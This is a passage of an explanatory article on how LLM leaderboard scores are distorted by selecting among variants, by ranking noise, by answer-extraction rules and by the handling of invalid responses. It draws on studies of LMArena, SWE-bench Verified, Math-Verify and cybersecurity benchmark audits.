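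"Better" here also means preferred by the people who vote on the Arena. Singh and colleagues found that adding Arena conversations to a model's training data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same models scored between 64.4% and 66.5%, and the one trained without Arena data did best. LMArena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by an LLM and isn't representative of the Arena's live votes. Even so, the experiment shows that a real gain on one kind of prompt may not carry over to another. A developer who picks the variant that Arena voters like best could likewise see no gain on other kinds of prompts.

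### Do fresh votes remove the luck?

Votes cast after the choice can't have influenced it, so they contain none of the lucky excess. If the published score combines V old votes with F fresh ones, the expected excess falls to about

V / (V + F)

of its original size. Take the best of 20 identical variants, chosen after 3,000 votes each, with an excess of 12 points. After 2,000 fresh votes the excess is about 7 points, and after 30,000 it is about 1. LMArena is therefore right that luck fades, but much of it can remain in the first weeks after a release, when interest in the score is highest. Discarding the old votes would remove it at once, at the cost of a noisier score until enough new votes came in.

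The Arena's rules have changed several times since the dispute. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the resulting score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 27 May, put this into effect. It also stated for the first time that all developers may test several variants before release. Singh and colleagues, who saw no private models from universities, had concluded that only some developers knew they could do this. LMArena had argued that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

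According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), a "preliminary" label replaced this rule in practice on 18 September 2025. The label applies to any model that was anonymous during testing and later became public, however many variants the developer tried. Both the policy as of 30 April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), and the most recent version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep the label.

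The new rule covers more models but is less precise. The label stays until a model has "enough fresh votes", but Arena does not give a number. Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes before publishing a score, though it says scores usually have more. The 2025 policy normally required 3,000, or fewer if the confidence interval was already small enough to separate the model from its neighbours. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 20 identical variants could score about 20 points too high by luck.

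Developers may still withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and Arena shares the results with them privately. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and doesn't require anyone to publish how many there were. But a developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before the public release must confirm in writing that the model on the Arena is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model.

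### Ranking selects even when nobody hides anything

Suppose twenty developers each enter one model and the leaderboard publishes every score. If the models are equally good, the one in first place got there by luck, and its score is as inflated as the best score one developer would get from testing twenty prompts. The last-place score is too low for the same reason.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) defines *rank-induced bias* as the average amount by which the score at position k on a leaderboard exceeds the true accuracy of whichever model holds that position. At k = 1, this is the winner's curse. Making the test questions private doesn't remove the bias, because it comes from using a limited number of questions and sorting the results.

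To estimate the bias, Xu and colleagues use the grade of every model on every item. For SWE-bench Verified, they had results for 173 entries on 500 bugs, from a version of the leaderboard dated February 2026. Most entries combine a model with agent software. The procedure is a bootstrap that draws fewer items than the original test contains:

1. Draw m items at random from the N in the test, allowing repeats. With N = 500 they use N^0.9, or 268. Each item brings the grades of all 173 entries with it, so if a bug is easy for everyone, all their scores rise together.
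2. Score and rank the entries on the drawn items.
3. For each position in this new ranking, take the entry there and subtract its score on the full test from its score on the drawn items.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences for each position.
5. Multiply each average by √(m/N), because scores on 268 items are noisier than scores on 500.
6. Subtract the result from the published score in that position.

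An ordinary bootstrap, which would draw all 500 items, corrects too little when models are nearly tied. Drawing fewer items adds noise, so closely matched models swap places more often. For two equally good models with independent results, the correction removes on average

1 / √(1 + m/N)

of the excess. That is 81% with 268 items, up from 71% with the ordinary bootstrap. A simulation by Xu and colleagues gave almost the same result. With two models whose true accuracies were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.23 points too high before the correction and 0.22 afterwards.

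Drawing even fewer items would remove more of the bias in a near tie, but it would also hide real differences. When the two models were 10 points apart, the better one nearly always won and its score needed almost no correction, but the procedure still subtracted 0.18 points with 268 items and 0.82 points with 41. No single setting is best for every leaderboard, though Xu and colleagues found in further simulations that N^0.9 was close to the best choice unless all the models were tied.

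### What the correction changes

The correction lowers the two entries tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%, and the third-place entry from 78.8% to 78.2%, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.4 points to 0.1. These changes are small compared with the effect of wrong patches that pass the tests, which Yu and colleagues put at an average of 14.6 points, but large compared with the differences that developers announce as records.

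The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, which is equivalent to four bugs. Seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points, the amount by which Xu and colleagues estimate the leading scores are inflated. Those seven may still have been real improvements, because the estimate describes the leaderboard of February 2026, and each earlier record was probably inflated too, so the inflation would partly cancel out when one record is compared with the next.

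A four-bug lead is still weak evidence that the new agent is better. Suppose the two agents get different results on 60 of the 500 bugs, and the new agent solves 32 of those while the old one solves 28. If a coin flip decided which agent solved each of those 60 bugs, the new agent would solve at least 32 of them about a third of the time.

The same 5,000 draws also show how secure each position is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%, with ties shared between the tied entries. For each entry, Xu and colleagues calculate a range of positions that covers at least 80% of the draws. This range is 1 to 6 for both leaders and 2 to 13 for the fourth-placed entry.

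They then group the entries into tiers. The first tier starts with the leader, and each subsequent entry on the leaderboard joins if its range shares at least one position with the ranges of all the entries already in the tier. The first entry that doesn't fit starts the second tier. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 entries belong to the first tier, because all 13 could plausibly be in sixth place.

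The size of the first tier depends on how much certainty the reader wants. It grows to 15 entries if the ranges cover 90% of the draws, and to 29 if they cover 99%. Two entries in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, because their ranges can overlap even when the difference between them is fairly clear. Someone choosing between the first and the thirteenth would learn more by comparing their grades bug by bug.

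Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The table shows seven of them, with the adjustment to the top score in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Top score (%) | Adjustment | Models in first tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
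| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3 | 0.87 | 4 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.18 | 1 |
| LiveBench, all categories | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 0.12 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |

The adjustment exceeded one point on 7 of the 14 benchmarks, and more than one model shared the first tier on 12 of the 14. The largest adjustments were on tests with only 50 items, but the leader's margin also matters. The telecom test is fairly small, yet its leader was so far ahead that it owed little to luck. A small adjustment doesn't mean that the order is settled, since WildBench has the smallest adjustment and still no clear winner.

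Halving the 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified with the same models would take about 2,000 bugs instead of 500.

### How well does the correction work?

Nobody knows the true accuracy of the models on a real leaderboard, so Xu and colleagues checked the correction by splitting each benchmark in half. They used one half to rank the models and calculate the adjustments, then scored the same models on the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits of each benchmark and averaged the errors. Across the 14 benchmarks, the average size of the error for first place was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. The correction roughly halved the error for second to fifth place. A leaderboard based on half the items has about 1.4 times the bias of the full one, so the uncorrected figure overstates the problem on the real leaderboards.

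They also simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, setting the true accuracies themselves. The correction reduced the average overstatement of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error for a single leaderboard (the root mean squared error) fell less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, so most of the uncertainty about any particular winner remained.

The method assumes that the items are independent draws from one population. SWE-bench Verified doesn't quite meet this assumption, because its 500 bugs come from only 12 projects, and an agent that handles one Django bug well may handle others well too. Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the mix of projects held roughly constant, and again with bugs from the same project drawn together. Both versions changed the adjustment for first place by less than 0.1 points, although some other benchmarks were more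 sensitive.

Their proof that the correction works also assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. They call this an idealisation and warn that the correction may subtract too much when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise. The correction also uses one stored set of responses, so it doesn't account for how responses would vary if the models were run again.

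The bootstrap also doesn't account for selection before the leaderboard. It can rerank only the entries whose grades it has, so it treats a model that beat 26 private variants the same as one that its developer entered without any testing. Arena could estimate this effect better because it ran the private tests and knows their results. It already corrects its ratings for other biases. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two that Arena found in May in votes from a new kind of match. One favoured the model on the left of the screen, and the other favoured models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation.

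## How much can the rule for reading answers change a score?

Software has to extract an answer from each response before a leaderboard can rank models. Changing the extraction rule may move a model's score by less than a point if the model follows the requested format closely. If it doesn't, the same stored responses can score 0.3% under one rule and 80.0% under another.

### One response, six readings

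Suppose a question asks which fraction equals 0.375. Option A is 1/3, B is 3/8, C is 2/5 and D is 5/8. A model writes:

> A is too small, because 1/3 is about 0.333. Dividing 3 by 8 gives 0.375, so the answer is `\boxed{B}`. D is what remains if you subtract that from 1.
>
> I hope this helps!

The `\boxed{}` command comes from LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, and developers train many models to put their final answers inside it. The table shows what six common rules would extract from this response.

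| Rule | Answer extracted | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| First letter from A to D standing alone | A | Wrong |
| Last such letter | D | Wrong |
| Letter on the final line | None | Invalid |
| Letter after "ANSWER:" | None | Invalid |
| Contents of the box | B | Correct |
| An LLM asked which option the response chose | Probably B | Correct |

A human reader would have no doubt that the model chose B. But the first two rules are reasonable, because taking the first letter works for a model that answers and then explains, and taking the last letter works for one that reasons first.

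Many parsers try several rules in order. Berriche and colleagues publish one that they used for comparisons in their audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. It searches from the end of the response each time, looking first for a line with "Answer:" and a letter, then for a line with only a single letter, then for a line that starts with a letter from A to D, and finally for any such letter standing alone. On the response above, the first two rules would find nothing and the third would return A, because the paragraph starts with "A is too small". As published, the third rule checks only the start of the line, so it would also read a line starting with "Because" as B.

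A rule can also extract an answer where the model gave none. On one task in the audit, Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, wrote an explanation or repeated the list of options on 950 of 1,072 questions. The parser took the first option letter in the response, which in a repeated list is A, so a repeated list counted as correct whenever the gold answer was A.

Another task asks the model for a code that describes how severe a software flaw is, and tells it to put the code on the last line. One rule reads only that line, while another takes the last code anywhere in the response. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same responses. The results differed for 30.4% of the responses in which at least one rule found a code. The figure was 96.5% for Primus-Merged, which often gave a code and then drifted into unrelated text, and zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

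### Finding an answer and judging whether it matches

After extracting an answer, the scorer must check whether it is equivalent to the gold answer, which is easy for a letter but harder for a formula.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) measures the two steps on responses from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two open-weight models. The researchers had noticed that two scorers differed by about 20 points on the same responses to MATH-500. Their prompt asked for a last line starting with "Answer:", but Qwen3's developers had trained it to box its answers, and it often boxed the answer without adding that line. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under three scorers, with eight responses to each of the 500 problems.

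| Where the scorer looks | How it compares answers | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line | As text, after tidying | 18.6 | 35.1 |
| "Answer:" line, otherwise the box | As text, after tidying | 78.2 | 71.7 |
| Box or other recognised expression | By algebra | 96.4 | 94.5 |

Reading the answer from the box added 59.6 points to the 8B model's score. The third scorer, a program called Math-Verify, added another 18.2, mostly because it counts equivalent forms as equal, such as 0.5 and 1/2 or 2√2 and √8. It also has its own extraction rules, so some of the 18.2 points may come from those instead. The models' ranking also depends on the scorer, with the first putting the 14B model 16 points ahead and the other two putting the 8B model ahead.

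Switching from the second scorer to the third added only one to three points on the AIME competition problems. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so two correct answers rarely look different.

A more lenient comparison can be less accurate. If a question asks for x² − 2x + 1 in factored form, the gold answer is (x − 1)². An algebraic check will also accept a response that copies the expression from the question, because the two expressions are equal. Comparing text may work better when a question asks for an answer in a particular form.

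The same problems had affected thousands of published scores. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company re-scored all 3,751 models on its leaderboard for open models. The maths section had 1,324 difficult problems, and models had to end each answer with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The old parser missed answers phrased any other way. It also failed on many matrices and intervals, and rejected 0.333333 when the gold answer was 1/3.

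With Math-Verify, the average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points, but the gains were very uneven. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually boxed their answers and the old parser couldn't read them. On the two algebra sections, some models gained nearly 90 points.

### Three readings of the same cybersecurity answers

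In Berriche and colleagues' audit, the largest difference between extraction rules was on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. The audit covered 48,662 questions across eight benchmarks and tested ten models: two proprietary, four general open-weight and four specialised in cybersecurity. The researchers first reproduced each benchmark's original procedure, then reran everything with standard settings and an LLM judge.

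They re-scored stored responses to study extraction alone. RedSage-Bench's software computes three scores from each set of responses, and its developers don't specify which one is official. Exact match requires the response to contain only the gold answer, while prefix match requires it to start with the gold answer. The third method uses a pattern to search the text for a letter. The table gives the results for six of the ten models, in per cent.

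| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged often gave the right letter and then kept writing, so it failed almost every exact match. RedSage-Qwen3, which comes from the same researchers as the benchmark, ranks seventh of the ten models under exact match and joint fourth under prefix match. The top two models also swap places, but less than a point separates them.

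GPT-OSS-20B is a different case because none of the three rules gave it a score above 25.5%, which is about what random guessing would get with four options. But when Berriche and colleagues changed the prompt and settings and generated new responses, it scored above 80% on all five parts of the benchmark.

### What the parser didn't cause

Several of the audit's worst failures happened before extraction. RedSage-Bench's original settings ended a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6, which reasons before it answers, produced a line break during its reasoning, so its responses were empty and it scored 0.0%. Without the stop rule and with enough room to finish, it scored 85.9%.

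GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a benchmark called SecEval, the same as Primus-Merged's exact-match score but for an unrelated reason. SecEval allowed five tokens per response, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The software saved the error messages as responses, and the parser found a few letters in them that matched the correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

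The prompt for a third benchmark, CyberMetric, specified the reply format "ANSWER: X". On 404 of 500 questions, Gemma-4 copied the X instead of replacing it with the letter of an answer choice, so a better parser couldn't have recovered an answer.

The audit's main result on rankings is that nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark under the standard procedure. Question sampling is unlikely to explain these moves, because when the researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. But the standard procedure changed prompts, settings and extraction together, and on some benchmarks it also stopped excluding invalid responses from the total, so the result doesn't measure the effect of parsers alone.

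Berriche and colleagues made two more comparisons to separate the causes. First, they applied the same simple parser to the old and new responses and compared the resulting rankings. Then they compared the rankings that this parser and the LLM judge produced from the new responses. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

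| Benchmark | New responses, same parser | Same responses, judge instead of parser |
|---|---|---|
| AthenaBench | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| SecBench | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| SecEval | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| MMLU-CS | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| CyberMetric | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| SECURE | 0.80 | 0.58 |

On five of the eight benchmarks, the new responses changed the ranking more than the new way of reading them did. On AthenaBench, replacing the parser changed almost nothing. However, the second column may understate the problem in the original benchmarks because it uses responses to the improved prompts, which are probably easier to read.

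### Why uneven errors do more harm

Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and the parser misses a fraction m of its correct answers. If the parser never credits a wrong answer, the reported score is

a × (1 − m)

If the parser misses 10% of correct answers from every model, two models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% score 72% and 63%. Both scores are too low, but the ranking is correct. If it misses 20% of the first model's correct answers and none of the second's, they score 64% and 70%, and the weaker model ranks first.

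*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a language model for European languages, compares a pattern-based parser with a human reader on 100 responses per model and test. The researchers asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to end with "the answer is X". The table shows the scores for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B, in per cent.

| Test | Gemma, parser | Gemma, human | Qwen, parser | Qwen, human |
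|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80 | 80 | 79 | 85 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59 | 59 | 59 | 73 |
| GPQA Diamond | 46 | 46 | 54 | 62 |
| GSM8K | 82 | 93 | 59 | 90 |

On MMLU, Gemma leads by one question when the parser grades the responses, and Qwen leads by five when the human reader does. With 100 questions, neither gap is strong evidence about which model knows more. But the human and the parser graded the same responses, so the six answers that Qwen lost aren't sampling noise. The problem is clearer on the other tests. On MMLU-Pro, the parser's scores don't show Qwen's 14-point lead, and on GSM8K they turn a three-point difference into 23 points. The researchers attribute such errors to formatting that the parser couldn't handle, such as bold or boxed text.

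*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison with 36 models and 15 tests. The researchers used an LLM to label each response correct or incorrect, and the LLM's labels agreed with human readers 97.5% of the time on a sample of 3,212 responses. They then calculated how much pattern-based grading changed each model's score and rank.

On multiple-choice tests, Qwen-3-32B lost 23.8 points and fell about 18 places, while Gemma-3-27B lost nothing. Nearly all of Qwen's loss occurred because the software extracted its answer but failed to match it to the gold answer. On maths tests, Llama-3-70B lost 30.4 points, mainly because the parser found no answer.

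Their results for tests that ask for a fact from a passage show that the size of an error may matter little to a model's rank if the error affects every model. Gemma-3-27B lost 28.7 points but fell only about two places, because most other models also lost heavily. The error left Llama-3-70B's score 18.4 points too low but raised its rank by more than six places.

### When training appears to teach reasoning

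The rule for reading answers can especially distort a comparison of a model before and after training, because training can change how the model writes its answers. In 2025, several papers reported that reinforcement learning greatly improved the mathematical reasoning of Qwen models, even when the rewards had little to do with correct answers. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven such papers and found that most reported scores for the original models that were well below those from Qwen's developers or independent tests.

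One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. *Spurious Rewards* reported gains of 28.8 points from training with correct answers as the reward, 21.4 from random rewards, and 16.4 from rewarding only the answer's format. If the true starting score was 15 points higher, those gains shrink to about 14, 6 and 1.

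The last figure suggests that a model that lost 15 points because of its format may have won them back by learning the format, without getting any better at maths. A second paper among the seven, on reinforcement learning from a single example, may have the same problem. *Spurious Rewards* also tested that method and reported a gain of 24.4 points, which would shrink to about 9 if measured from the higher starting score.

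These subtractions are rough. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and had to guess why each baseline was low. Sampling settings could have contributed, as well as parsing. They also couldn't re-score the trained models, which hadn't been released. If a better evaluation would also have raised the scores after training, more of the reported gain was real than the subtractions suggest. Their evidence shows that the papers hadn't established an improvement in reasoning, but it doesn't rule one out.

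*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* partly fills this gap by applying the same scorers before and after training. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write shorter solutions, which cut its average response on MATH-500 from about 4,900 tokens to 2,050. The trained model also used plainer formatting and more often followed the instruction to write an "Answer:" line. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

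| Scorer | Before training | After training | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line, compared as text | 18.6 | 85.0 | +66.4 |
| Line or box, compared as text | 78.2 | 85.7 | +7.5 |
| Math-Verify | 96.4 | 93.0 | −3.4 |

The same training appears to improve performance greatly or reduce it slightly, depending on the scorer. Using one scorer for both columns, as the researchers recommend, doesn't solve the problem, because every row does that and the results still differ between rows. The scorer also has to read both styles of answer equally well.

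Even Math-Verify missed some correct answers. After training, the model sometimes wrote an answer such as "Answer: Evelyn" without a box, and Math-Verify's default settings recognise unboxed answers only if they are numbers or simple arithmetic. The researchers added a second pass that reads the "Answer:" line. This added 3.2 points to the score after training and at most 0.7 to the score before it, which makes the two scores almost equal. However, the new scorer gives credit if either pass matches the gold answer, so a model that boxed one answer and wrote a different one on the "Answer:" line would get two chances.

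### Can an LLM read the answers instead?

An LLM can recognize answers that are in bold, worded unusually or placed in the middle of a paragraph. In the *EuroLLM-22B* comparison, the average score from three LLM judges was within two points of the human score for every model and test. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 210 million parameters, to judge answers. It agreed with their labels on 98.5% of MMLU responses, compared with 88.1% for pattern-based grading. However, the same LLM produced both the training and test labels, so some of that agreement may come from the smaller model repeating the LLM's mistakes.

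LLM extractors and pattern-based parsers make different mistakes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) asked people to record the option chosen in each of 1,000 responses, or to mark the response as having no valid answer. They compared these labels with the output of a pattern-based parser and two versions of xFinder, an LLM trained to extract answers. When models reasoned freely, the larger version of xFinder agreed with people more than the parser did, with scores of 89.7 and 84.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between people was 97.0.

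People and xFinder disagreed mostly on responses that people had marked as having no valid answer but xFinder had read as choosing an option. One response contained reasoning that most Venus figurines come from Europe, followed by "Answer: B. Africa", although Europe was option A. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses with this kind of contradiction and another 1,000 containing arguments for several options. The larger xFinder model marked only 1.9% of the first group and 10.9% of the second as invalid.

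They also suspected that xFinder sometimes answered the question itself. To test this, they wrote ambiguous responses that didn't choose an option. With one wording, the larger xFinder still extracted an answer from 58.9% of these responses on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. Of those answers, 68.2% were correct, whereas random guessing would have been correct 25% of the time. A model that replied to every question this way would therefore score about 40% on MMLU-Redux, and about 56% on a set of school science questions, without answering any of them.

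The smaller xFinder, with 500 million parameters, extracted an answer from up to 96.9% of the responses that contained none, but its choices were no more accurate than guesses. The stronger extractor inflates scores more because it can work out the correct answer itself when the response doesn't give one.

Molfese and colleagues wrote these responses to expose a weakness, so the responses don't show how often it affects ordinary tests. Both extractors are also small and old. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge and instructed it not to correct or infer answers. In one case, a model began with the right category for a software flaw, then contradicted itself repeatedly and never settled on an answer. The judge correctly recorded no answer. It was correct on 113 of 120 deliberately difficult responses.

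The judge's prompt included the gold answer because one request covered both extraction and grading. This may lead a judge to interpret a vague response too generously. An evaluator can avoid this by extracting the answer without the gold answer in the prompt, then comparing the two in a separate step.

### Making answers easier to read

An evaluator can ask for a stricter format instead of improving the parser. In Molfese and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Redux, the pattern-based parser failed to find an answer in 8.2% of responses when models reasoned step by step, but in only 0.6% when the prompt required a fixed format.

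The fixed format lowered the eight models' average score from 60.3% with step-by-step reasoning to 58.0% when xFinder read the answers. When the parser read them, the averages were 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed format, so someone who used only the parser would have concluded that reasoning made no difference.

Another option is to skip extraction and take whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next token. This always produces an answer, but it doesn't measure the same thing as extraction, because the model gets no chance to reason first. On RedSage-Bench, switching to this method raised Gemma-4's score from 45.7% to 86.6% and lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%.

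### When the rule makes little difference

Extraction matters least when answers are letters or whole numbers and every model follows the format, so a more sophisticated parser helps little in those cases. For example, GPT-5.4's three scores on RedSage-Bench differ by half a point.

Some re-scoring has also left rankings almost intact. When Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-grade the responses of nine models, it agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of verdicts, and the two graders' rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The top four models on Hugging Face's overall leaderboard, which combined maths with other tests, kept their places after the change to Math-Verify.

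A high correlation across many models can hide a serious error for one of them. If one model in a ranking of 50 falls ten places and the ten below it each move up one, the correlation is still 0.99. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, many models gained 200 places or more while the top four stayed where they were. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore reassuring only about the ranking as a whole, since a model trained to write answers in an unusual way could still be misplaced.

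A strict parser is also right for some purposes. If a company's software will read the model's output, the score should count an answer in the wrong format as a failure. Berriche and colleagues reviewed their eight benchmarks and found that none was meant to test formatting. For a test of cybersecurity knowledge, Primus-Merged's 80.0% is closer to what a reader wants to know than its 0.3%.

### Choosing a parser by its score

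Choosing the parser that gives the highest score means selecting on held-out results, just like choosing the best of twenty prompts, even though the model's responses don't change.

Luck usually contributes little to the resulting error. If two equally good parsers disagree on 20 of 500 items, and exactly one is right each time, reporting the higher score adds about 0.4 points on average. The increase is small because the parsers agree on the other 480 items.

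Lenient parsers are a bigger problem. A rule that marks a response correct if the gold letter appears anywhere in it would pass the response about 0.375 whether the gold answer were A, B or D, because the response mentions all three. A parser that reads one letter from the text can never score higher than this rule, since it can be right only when the gold letter appears. An evaluator who always keeps the highest total would therefore choose one of the worst rules available.

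Fixing a parser after a run can still be reasonable. Hugging Face began to investigate because Qwen models scored much lower than their developers had reported, but it then applied the new parser to all 3,751 models, including those whose scores nobody had questioned. A researcher who fixes the parser only when their own model does badly will correct the errors that hurt that model and leave the ones that hurt its rivals or the untrained baseline.

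An evaluator can use human readers to choose a parser without using the scores. The readers take a sample of responses from every model and, without seeing the gold answers, record the answer each response gives. The evaluator then keeps the parser that matches the human readings most often.

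## What should be done with malformed or missing answers?

Even a well-chosen parser will fail on some responses. A model may name two options, stop mid-sentence or return nothing. Under the strictest policy, the *no-repair rule*, the evaluator sets the extraction rule before the run, applies it unchanged and only once to each response exactly as the model wrote it, and counts every invalid response as wrong.

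Marking invalid responses as wrong leaves no room for favouritism, but it can badly understate what a model knows. The alternatives, leaving them out of the total or repairing them, can both overstate it.

### One run, four scores

Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice items. The parser can read 900 of the responses, and 630 of those are correct. Of the 100 it cannot read, 50 clearly state the right answer in the wrong format, 30 name several options including the right one, and 20 clearly state a wrong answer.

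| Treatment of the 100 invalid responses | Calculation | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 630 / 1,000 | 63 |
| Exclude them | 630 / 900 | 70 |
| Repair them without the gold answers | (630 + 50) / 1,000 | 68 |
| Repair them with the gold answers | (630 + 50 + 30) / 1,000 | 71 |

In the third row, a reader without the gold answers records what each response says. The reader accepts the 70 responses that clearly choose an option, of which 50 are right and 20 are wrong, and leaves the other 30 invalid because they don't settle on one. This repair is outcome-blind, and anyone could apply it to a new question.

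The last row adds 3 points by crediting those 30 responses too. A reader who knows that the answer is C will easily read "B or C, probably" as C, and would have read it as B if the gold answer had been B.

### Which responses belong in the total?

Excluding invalid responses gives the right score only if the model would have been correct on them as often as on the valid ones. In the example, 70% of the valid responses were correct but only 50% of the invalid ones were clearly correct, so exclusion gives a higher score than outcome-blind repair. Models may well produce more malformed answers on questions that are hard for them, and a model that answered only the easy questions would score very well under this policy.

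Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case in their cybersecurity audit. In one CTI-Bench task, the model must give the code for a software flaw's category. Gemma-4 gave a readable code in only two of its 1,000 responses, and both were correct. The benchmark's software excluded the other 998 and reported a score of 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%.

No parser could have extracted a valid answer from those 998 responses. Most contained text but no category code, and some just repeated a number. With the audit's standard prompt and settings, the model scored 70.9%. The 0.2% score is therefore accurate for the original configuration but is a poor measure of Gemma-4's knowledge of software flaws, and the 100% score is not an accurate measure of either.

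The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. The next table shows results for five models on CTI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. The share of invalid responses can be calculated from the two scores.

| Model | Invalid responses excluded (%) | Invalid responses wrong (%) | Share invalid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 74.9 | 67.2 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.2 | 60.4 | 14 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 67.6 | 49.8 | 26 |
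| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.1 | 24.7 | 63 |
| Foundation-Sec | 32.9 | 27.8 | 15 |

Llama scores twice as high as Foundation-Sec if invalid responses are left out, and slightly lower if they count as wrong. Readers may be unable to tell which method produced a published score. Only one of the eight benchmarks in the audit had documentation that specified the denominator.

With some scoring methods, it isn't obvious what score a missing answer should get. AthenaBench, another benchmark in the audit, grades predictions of a flaw's severity by their distance from the correct value, and its software drops any prediction it can't read. When Berriche and colleagues gave those predictions the largest possible error instead, nine of the ten models lost points, with a median loss of 55.9.

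An invalid answer can even be worth more than a wrong one. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, tested two small models on whether a text supports or contradicts a claim. One of their datasets, SciFact, uses the score

F1 = 2C / (P + R)

where C is the number of abstracts for which the model gives the right label and the right evidence, P is the number it submits and R is the number that are relevant. An invalid answer means that the model submits nothing for that abstract, so P is smaller. If C is 60 and P and R are both 100, the score is 60%. If ten of the wrong answers had been unreadable, P would be 90 and the score would rise to 63%.

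### From trimming spaces to editing by hand

Repairs range from trivial changes to rewriting the answer.

| Change | Example | Source of the graded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trim spaces | " B " becomes "B" | The response |
| Use a more tolerant parser | Accept a boxed B as well as "ANSWER: B" | The response |
| Have an LLM re-read the response | An LLM reports that the response chose B | The response, or the LLM reading it |
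| Ask the model again | "Reply with one letter only" | A second response |
| Edit by hand | A person adds a missing bracket to a program | The model and the person |

After the first two changes, the graded answer still comes from the model's original response, although a tolerant parser can pick the wrong part of it. Once an LLM re-reads the response, the graded answer may be one the original model never wrote.

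In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of an earlier study that had used a second LLM to extract answers. One task was to join the last letters of several words, so the answer for "Ann Lee Bob" would be "neb". Models often put hyphens or spaces between the letters, and the second LLM sometimes removed them, which could turn a wrong answer into a right one. Nguyen and colleagues object that such a parser "modifies the prediction rather than extracting it". Even trimming spaces can therefore correct an answer if the task tests spacing.

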